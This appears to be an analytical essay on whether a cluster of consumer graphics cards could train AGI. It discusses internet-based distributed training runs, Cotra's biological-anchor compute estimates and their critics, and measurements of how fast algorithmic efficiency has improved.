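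AI Impacts estimated that the price of communication falls tenfold every four years. If that has held since 2015, the price range for 2026 is roughly $400,000 to $12 million, which a company could afford but most hobbyists could not. The estimate also assumes that an AGI must pass as many signals across a computer as the brain passes between neurons. A design that kept most of its communication inside each chip would be much cheaper.

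### Running and training over a network

A trained model can run on several machines even when the links between them are slow. Each machine holds some of the model's layers and sends its results to the next. For Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, these results are 8,192 numbers for each token (a word or word fragment). At two bytes per number, they take about 0.13 milliseconds to send over a link that carries a billion bits per second. Internet delays are much longer, but BigScience's *Petals*, which splits models among volunteers' machines, still runs Llama 2 at up to six tokens per second, faster than most people speak.

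A brain-like system might have to exchange more. Christiano estimates that the brain moves about 10⁹ bytes per second over long distances. A 10 Gbit/s link, which ordinary network cards can provide, would carry slightly more than that.

Training is harder because it must keep every parameter in sync across the machines. Normally each chip uses part of a batch of data to calculate how the parameters should change, and then the chips combine their results. This can happen several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

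Suppose two machines are training a model with 100 billion parameters, and each update takes two bytes per parameter, or 200 GB. This is 1,600 billion bits, so sending it over a 1 Gbit/s link takes 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes. Chips in the same data-centre server can exchange several hundred gigabytes per second, so they could transfer the same update in under a second. Sending 100,000 updates over the 1 Gbit/s link would take five years.

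Home connections are even slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes an upload speed of 0.06 Gbit/s and calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model in the normal way would take 5,000 years.

### Synchronising less often

Machines can avoid most of this waiting by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each machine or group of machines trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. They then average their changes, and all continue from the result. In the example above, exchanging updates every 500 steps would reduce the waiting from five years to about four days.

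The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the groups learn less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI cites a finding that going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If this pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a normal one.

Later methods also shrink each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each group divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each group recorded what it had left out and added most of it to its next set of changes, so small but consistent changes were eventually sent. With this compression, a machine in the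 earlier example could send its update in about 22 seconds, though it would also have to download the other machines' updates.

Memory is a harder problem for gaming cards. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine must store the values it uses to update each parameter as well as the parameter itself. A 24 GB card alone can therefore train a model of only about 1.5 billion parameters. Pipeline methods get round this limit by giving each machine a few layers, as in *Petals*, but during training the machines must also send corrections back through the layers. These methods suit larger models better, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passed between them but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

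### The largest models trained over the internet

Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, appears to be the largest model that anyone has fully trained over the internet and documented in detail. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, and at least 70 took part over the run. Lidin and colleagues report that the groups spent 70 seconds exchanging data for every 20 minutes of computing. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with a seventh as many parameters, needed about 8 minutes of data exchange for every 38 minutes of computing.

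Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a test of knowledge in many academic subjects. Llama 2, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

However, each group needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, not ordinary hardware. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says renting them costs about $50 an hour and almost nobody can join on those terms. His team split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages and trained three copies of it on 48 separate A100s, an older data-centre chip that rents for as little as $1.25 an hour. They compressed the data sent between stages 64-fold, and the system trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one data centre.

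Cruz's team stopped the run after two days because of the cost. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B. At 9,000 tokens per second, the system would have needed almost four years to reach Covenant-72B's total. The run therefore showed that the method works at this size but did not produce a useful model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Chips |
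|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s |

0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant-72B's record. The company says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbit/s links in July 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it had begun retraining the model publicly and would release the results.

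Runs on gaming hardware have produced much smaller models. Pluralis, a company that develops pipeline methods, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards across the internet. That is more cards than Cannell estimates training an AGI would take, but the model is small enough that five RTX 4090s could hold everything needed to train it. BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) mentions a run that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming cards and reportedly cost $6,500.

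Recent training runs outside data centres have largely answered the objection that slow links make such training impossible. But Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest completed runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as Grok 4, and Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch gave for those runs. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, therefore goes too far in claiming that recent runs have answered every major objection.

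### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the main limit. The methods for reducing communication can be combined, though nobody has tested all the combinations at scale. Gathering enough chips is harder. Covenant's network ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly a three-hundredth of what a frontier data centre could achieve.

Internet runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. It considers two precedents:

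- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4.
- The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

Two comparisons, one of them with Bitcoin, suggest that internet networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. Epoch AI concludes that these networks are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. The Bitcoin comparison is more optimistic and depends on people having as strong a financial reason to contribute AI chips as they have to mine Bitcoin.

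Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines particularly well. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training machines adjust the model to make successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts takes most of the work, and other machines can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. They only have to download new copies and send back text. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines or groups of machines in this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model that had already gone through its original training elsewhere.

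Large AI companies can also spread training over several sites, but they link whole data centres with dedicated fibre instead of relying on home connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could share a 10-gigawatt training run. Data movement eventually limits even the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that it will hold back language model training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP unless training methods change.

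A group with its own commodity cluster would reach its limit much sooner. If a thousand RTX 4090s ran at 31% of their peak speed, the share that Cruz's team achieved with A100s, they could repeat the computation behind Covenant-72B in about seven months. A run a thousand times larger, about the size of Grok 4's, would take the same cluster about 600 years.

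## Estimates of training compute and how they have held up

As of September 2025, the largest training run with a published estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousand RTX 4090s would need about 190 years at peak speed to repeat it. Training an AGI might take far less compute than Grok 4 did, or far more. Because no AGI exists to measure, researchers estimate the compute by starting from an anchor, a known quantity such as the computation in a human lifetime, and adjusting it.

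*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt. It combines six anchors into one probability distribution. Cotra's target was transformative AI, which she pictured as raising world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. A system might do that while leaving some kinds of work to people, so this target may be a lower bar than AGI.

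### The lifetime anchor

The simplest anchor assumes that training an AGI takes as much computation as a human brain performs between infancy and peak productivity. Cotra puts that period at 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand RTX 4090s could perform that many operations in about 140 days at peak speed, so if the anchor is right without adjustment, a university or a small company could afford to train an AGI.

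Cotra doubts that machines can learn so efficiently, and multiplies the total by 1,000. The result, 10²⁷ FLOP, would take the same cluster 380 years. She calls the size of the factor somewhat arbitrary, but gives several reasons for a large one:

- Machine learning already uses more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of play.
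- A larger model costs more for each second of experience and also needs more experience. A model ten times larger therefore takes about a hundred times more computation to train.
- Paul Christiano compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. Ours tended to take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.
- Babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and physical objects that a machine would have to learn.

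She then further lowered the probability that training would take little compute. AlphaStar, the training run that used the most compute in 2019, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. She reasoned that if ten or a hundred times as much compute could produce transformative AI, some rich company would already have done it. This adjustment raised her median for the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave the anchor only a 5% weight.

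Byrnes defends the lifetime anchor in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumes, without fully believing it, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from deep neural networks, that people could understand it, and that nobody has found it yet. If so, companies haven't trained such a system because they don't know how, and the amount of data existing networks need is little evidence of how much it would need. He thinks training could plausibly cost less than $10 million, by which he means a probability of perhaps more than 25%.

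Byrnes also argues that Cotra counts one inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted neurons into FLOP, and Byrnes estimates that hardware performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Adding another factor of 1,000 because human products are generally less efficient than natural ones would count that inefficiency again. Byrnes expects the true factor to fall below one after a few years of engineering, because running the brain's algorithm directly should take less computation than simulating its neurons.

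The double-counting objection weakens the comparison with other technologies, but not the evidence that neural networks need many lifetimes of data. Byrnes can set that evidence aside only by assuming a different algorithm, so his case that training could take little compute depends on someone discovering one.

Even if researchers had the algorithm, a commodity cluster might struggle to finish training in 140 days, because it would have to run one mind at about 80 times human speed. Byrnes estimates that if 400 chips each simulated a small cube of brain, 8 × 10⁹ to 1.6 × 10¹¹ signals would cross between chips for each second of the brain's time, about a thousandth of all its signals. At 80 times human speed and one byte per signal, each chip would have to send 1.6 to 32 gigabytes per second. Using 1,000 cards would roughly halve the load on each. A 10 Gbit/s link carries 1.25 gigabytes per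 second, so ordinary networking might be just fast enough or more than ten times too slow. Running the algorithm directly could need less traffic than simulating the brain, and a run longer than 140 days would need less bandwidth. Byrnes guesses that researchers would need as few as one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller experiments.

### Anchors based on neural networks

Cotra put most weight on a family of estimates that take only the size of the model from the brain. The rest comes from measurements of how neural networks learn. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

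training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per learning episode) × (number of episodes)

For the first number she uses 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects the first designs to be less efficient. A network of that size built like those of 2020 would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The number of episodes grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Her median totals imply about 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ episodes, or 0.1 to 1 per parameter.

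Her largest source of uncertainty is the length of an episode, which she calls the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience is needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but might take years when it learns to run a company. Training takes about 10³¹ FLOP with a median episode of 32 seconds, 3 × 10³⁴ with nine hours, and 10³⁸ with one year.

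Real work mixes skills of many lengths, and the compute needed for training depends heavily on the proportions. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the average episode length from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

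Cotra's genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long episodes but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. She was sceptical that researchers could soon design anything so compact. A mouse has a genome of about the same size. Also, by this method, a model that learned new video games as well as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had built one by 2020.

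### Evolution as an upper bound

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the compute needed if machine learning is no better than natural selection at producing a mind. Cotra counts about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. She assumes that 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Large brains add little to this total, because the seven billion people alive when she wrote together performed fewer operations than the world's nematodes. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft that starts from thermodynamics instead, lowers the upper bound to 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which makes little practical difference.

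People mostly use the estimate of evolution's computation as an upper bound, since evolution did produce intelligence. Cotra gave about 90% odds that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than all the nervous systems counted in the evolution estimate perform in a second. If machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

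In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated the computing speed needed to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. They assumed 10²⁵ living neurons at a time, most in insects and other small animals, and got a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The low end seems to be a mistake, because their simplest neuron model, at about one FLOP/s per neuron, gives 10³⁴ FLOP/s. A year at that speed comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's figure.

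Engineers could search for intelligence much more efficiently than evolution, which was not directed at it. Much of natural selection acted on things like immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation an engineer would save, but suggested it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's total by 10 orders of magnitude leaves 10³¹ FLOP, and reducing it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which one gaming graphics card could do in two minutes. The evolution anchor therefore barely narrows down how much compute training needs.

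The evolutionary anchor's estimate may also not be a ceiling. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that the total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the creatures live, which evolution did not have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature and need far less computation. If they are wrong, the total could grow without any obvious limit.

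The other reason is a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to wonder about the odds would live on one of those planets. We therefore might not be able to infer anything about the odds from our own existence. If they were that low, a simulation of one Earth's worth of evolution would almost certainly produce no intelligent creature.

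How much this matters depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, and you are one of them. One school says you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who do exist, which leaves the two outcomes equally likely. Another says your existence favours the larger population by 100 to 1. Applied to evolution, the second rule makes it overwhelmingly more likely that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling a factual question almost without looking at evidence.

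Under the first rule, we have to look for abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools and have complex learning and memory. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, so some steps towards intelligence can't have needed extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from that ancestor, and the evolution of nervous systems may have needed such luck. No other species has evolved human-level intelligence, so the last steps could be hard too.

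Machine learning has since provided evidence without this problem, because researchers can count their failures as well as their successes. Language models acquired a wide range of human skills in training runs that used about 14 orders of magnitude less compute than the evolution anchor. This makes a requirement above 10⁴¹ FLOP less plausible than it was in 2012, though it doesn't prove that the remaining skills are within reach.

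The table shows how long each estimated training computation would take at peak speed. The last column assumes 10²¹ FLOP/s, a round figure for the largest data centres of 2026. Cotra's medians assume 2020 methods, and she assigned the remaining 10% of her probability to compute requirements above all of them.

| Estimate | Training FLOP | Cotra's weight | A thousand RTX 4090s | Largest data centres |
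|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10²⁴ | – | 140 days | 17 minutes |
| Grok 4, for comparison | 5 × 10²⁶ | – | 190 years | 6 days |
| Lifetime anchor, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3,800 years | 4 months |
| Neural network, short episodes | 10³¹ | 20% | 4 million years | 300 years |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 1 billion years | 95,000 years |
| Neural network, medium episodes | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 billion years | 950,000 years |
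| Neural network, long episodes | 10³⁸ | 15% | 4 × 10¹³ years | 3 billion years |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 4 × 10¹⁶ years | 3 × 10¹² years |

### Why the anchors disagree

Training takes about 20 times as much computation as a year's work for a person, and the ratio is far higher for a language model. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and producing a token takes about two. Whatever the model's size, the ratio is therefore three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens in a year's work.

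At three tokens per second, roughly the speed of speech, a model running continuously would produce about 95 million tokens in a year. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a ratio of about 9,500. For a model trained on 30 trillion, the ratio would be about a million. Karnofsky suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AGI, which is between the values implied by Cotra's short episodes (about 30 million) and her medium ones (about 100 billion).

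The human genome is too small to hold most of an adult brain's settings. It contains 6 × 10⁹ bits, or one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. That leaves room for a good learning algorithm and some useful biases, but it is a difficulty for the idea that evolution did most of the training in advance and childhood only completes it.

Another possibility is that language models learn much more than a person does. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times a person's knowledge, which would match its 100 lifetimes of reading. If breadth of knowledge explained the whole difference, a model with one person's knowledge would need only one person's reading. But Cotra points to substantial evidence that models need many more examples than people to learn a comparable skill, so breadth is probably only part of the explanation.

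The remaining possible explanation is that the brain uses a better learning algorithm, as Byrnes assumes. This fits well with the small genome, since an algorithm can be compact. It is also the most favourable explanation for a commodity cluster, because anyone who knew the algorithm could train a system with roughly the unadjusted 10²⁴ FLOP. But evolution's search for the algorithm may have taken up to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and people would have to find it by understanding instead of by search.

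### Whether machines spend computation as brains do

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they don't know the details.

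He argues that the computing power needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building minds, and that we can't use biology to predict how that requirement falls as knowledge grows. He cites Moravec, who then estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second. In 1988, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would come with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but without human-level AI.

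Yudkowsky also argues that the anchors are predictably too high. He says re-running evolution appealed only to people who had no idea how to design a mind, and that they were bound to find a method that needed less computation as they learned more. He expects the same to happen with training brain-sized networks. He is confident that a human-equivalent mind could run on fewer operations than a brain, partly because neurons are so slow. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, but a brain can do only about 100 in the time it takes to recognise something, so it has to make up for this with huge numbers of operations in parallel.

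Defenders of the report reply that an anchor can set an upper limit on the compute needed without giving the exact amount. If some known method would work with 10³⁴ FLOP, then the most efficient method needs no more than that, however differently it uses computation. In Cotra's neural network anchors, only the size of the network comes from biology, so the comparison with watts has less force against them than against the lifetime and evolution anchors. This is a fair defence of the forecasts, but on the question of ordinary hardware, defenders who make it concede most of Yudkowsky's point, since an upper limit of 10³⁴ FLOP can't show that a cluster capable of 10²⁴ FLOP is too small.

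Yudkowsky also doubted Cotra's assumption that better methods would halve the required computation every two to three years. At that rate, the methods of 2006, run with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, should have matched professional Go players. He plainly thought this absurd, and Cotra's assumption about how fast methods would improve turned out to cause the most error in her forecast.

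### How the forecast has held up

Cotra's *Biological Anchors* gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Alexander. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judges that Cotra got most of the hard parts right. She foresaw that progress would come from larger training runs, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

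Alexander draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Crox assessed Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development and gave a median date of 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating how fast methods would improve. They raised efficiency threefold a year, instead of by the expected 30% or so.

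Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress instead, because later research found faster gains on harder problems.

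Simple arithmetic shows where the error came from. The medium-episode anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 10¹¹ times GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³. Reaching it would take 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later still, partly because she capped the total gain from better methods (at a thousandfold for this anchor). When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030.

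Alexander says this matches the current mood. That is weak support for the anchors, because the new date still depends on the same guess about how much computation is enough, and a date's popularity is not evidence for that guess. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes a similar complaint. It calls the compute needed for AGI the hard part of the problem, says Cotra got it seriously wrong, and notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo improved on her model mainly by replacing the anchors with his own estimates. But nobody yet knows the right number, so the evidence doesn't show that she was seriously wrong. Yudkowsky later criticized the report's influence in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He believes its late dates steered funding at the expense of saner views.

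Alexander concedes that Cotra may have been partly lucky. Her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-episode anchor barely changes the result. He also relays a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as how fast methods improve. A range would have given early dates more weight.

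### What current systems imply for each anchor

AI companies passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor years ago. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, GPT-4 used about 20 lifetimes' worth, and Grok 4 about 500. None of them had anything like the economic effect Cotra describes. A lifetime's computation is therefore not enough with the methods used to build these models, but their results can't be used to test Byrnes's version, which depends on an algorithm nobody has found.

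The adjusted anchor has fared little better. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, roughly ten times Cotra's median of 10²⁸. Her distribution had a long upper tail, so this doesn't rule the anchor out. By the same conversion, the short-episode anchor was about 80 times larger than Grok 4's run, and the medium-episode anchor about 250,000 times larger.

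Alexander thinks events have ruled out the anchor with episodes of seconds. He cites the research group METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete half the time. Models had reached tasks of several hours when he wrote, and by May 2026 METR put the best at 16 hours or more, yet none of them was an AGI. But METR measures what a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's episodes are the experience it learns from. Language models do most of their early learning by predicting the next token, which is about as short as an episode can be. If they can then handle work that takes a person a day, the skills have carried over from short episodes to long tasks, as the short-episode anchor requires. This inference is less certain because models also practise longer tasks by trial and error later in training.

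The evidence on the genome anchor is mixed. Cotra's argument from video games has weakened, since GPT-6 Astra can now work out unfamiliar games without instructions. But current models do this with far more parameters than the genome has bytes, so they don't show that anyone can build a model as compact as the genome. The long-episode and evolution anchors remain untested, and nobody could afford to test them.

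These results are discouraging for a commodity cluster that uses existing methods. A thousand RTX 4090s can do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Methods would have to become about four million times as efficient as those of 2020 to bring even the short-episode anchor down to that level. If efficiency tripled every year, this would happen around 2034, and the medium-episode anchor would fall to the same level around 2041. Nobody knows whether such gains can continue for that long, and a cap like Cotra's would stop them well before they were large enough for either anchor.

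## How the hardware needed by real systems has changed

Methods improved faster than Cotra expected. The rate of improvement also determines how soon a commodity cluster can do what first required a data centre. Researchers can measure this rate from existing language models without knowing how much compute AGI needs.

### Three estimates of the savings

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year. The estimate uses test results from more than 200 models released between 2012 and 2023, which measure how well each model predicts the next word of a text. The paper takes a standard formula relating prediction error to the number of parameters and the amount of training text, adds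 terms that let each parameter and each word count for more every year, and fits the formula to the test results.

A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability is

C = k × log F + b

where F is its training FLOP and b stands for the quality of its methods and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share the same methods and data but differ in size, so their scores show how much capability extra compute buys. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

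This estimate depends heavily on k, which appears in the exponent. The first two Llama families give a four- or fivefold fall each year, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the yearly factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten common tests. For each score level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by his own judgement of each level was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

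The results for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the highest comes from six models released within seven months. A critic objected that developers of models such as Grok 3 had made up for inefficient methods with huge compute, so later models could easily match them with far less. When Scher left out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at about 16-fold. He guessed overall that the compute needed would fall 20-fold in the next year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but predicted a fall of about 13-fold for one level of the index.

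### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured how quickly others catch up with an existing result, which is easier than achieving it first. Once a capable model exists, a developer can train a smaller one on its output, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. Distillation can save a small cluster a lot of compute, but only after someone with more hardware has trained the first model.

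The 2024 estimate also leaves out everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. The most important of these steps is training it to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI estimates the saving from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some tests. But these models do more computation for each answer, so some of the computation has moved from training the model to running it.

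Hard targets make new methods look better. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an old method can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, but might need an almost unlimited increase to reach a hard one. Scores can also rise because developers tune their models to the tests. The companies with the most compute often have the best methods as well, so a statistical analysis can't cleanly separate their effects.

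Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Both threefold and 60-fold could fit that evidence, although 60-fold makes sense only for catching up.

### When a cluster could repeat Grok 4's training

Grok 4's training run would take a thousand RTX 4090s about 190 years at peak speed. Better methods would have to cut the computation needed by a factor of 190 before that cluster could train an equally capable model in one year. At a constant rate of progress, the wait in years is log 190 divided by the log of the factor by which the computation needed falls each year. The dates in the table are measured from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

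| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.8 years | spring 2030 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.9 years | mid-2028 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2.3 years | late 2027 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.9 years | mid-2027 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.3 years | late 2026 |

Cruz's team achieved 31% of peak speed over the internet. At that efficiency, the requirement would have to fall about 610-fold, which would take a year longer at the slowest rate and about three months longer at the fastest.

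Actual models came close much sooner than most of these dates suggest. Epoch AI uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates models on one scale. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 scores 147.4. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 1/86 as much as Grok 4. The thousand cards could do that training in 2.2 years at peak speed, or in about seven years at 31% of peak.

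Most of this 86-fold difference already existed between developers when Grok 4 came out, so it is weak evidence that methods improved over the six and a half months. A version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released in the same month as Grok 4 scored 145.8 with about a hundredth of the compute, and the two models' scores are well within each other's margin of error. Epoch AI also labels its figure for Grok 4's compute speculative.

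Kimi K2.5 is a better starting point for the forecast. With the cluster running at 31% of peak speed, the computation needed to train the model would have to fall about sevenfold for training to fit into a year. If it fell threefold each year, it would reach that level in late 2027. A large commodity cluster will probably be able to train a model with Grok 4's score within a few years, though such a model would still not be an AGI.

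### Savings that appear only at large scale

A forecast like this assumes that better methods help a small cluster as much as they help a data centre. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models, removed newer components, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They also compared transformers, the networks behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time.

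At the smallest scale, all the tested changes combined, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the computing power needed only about eightfold. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested changes brought the total to 76-fold. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gap arises because a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. Their LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the advantage is about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data also saves more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct.

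Methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 can do in two minutes. This is discouraging for someone with one PC, since chips that followed Moore's law would have improved 32-fold over the same time.

A cluster of a thousand cards could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in two days, enough to benefit from the advantages Gundlach and colleagues found at that scale. It would miss out only on methods that start to help with more computation than it can supply. Nobody knows how many future improvements will be like that.

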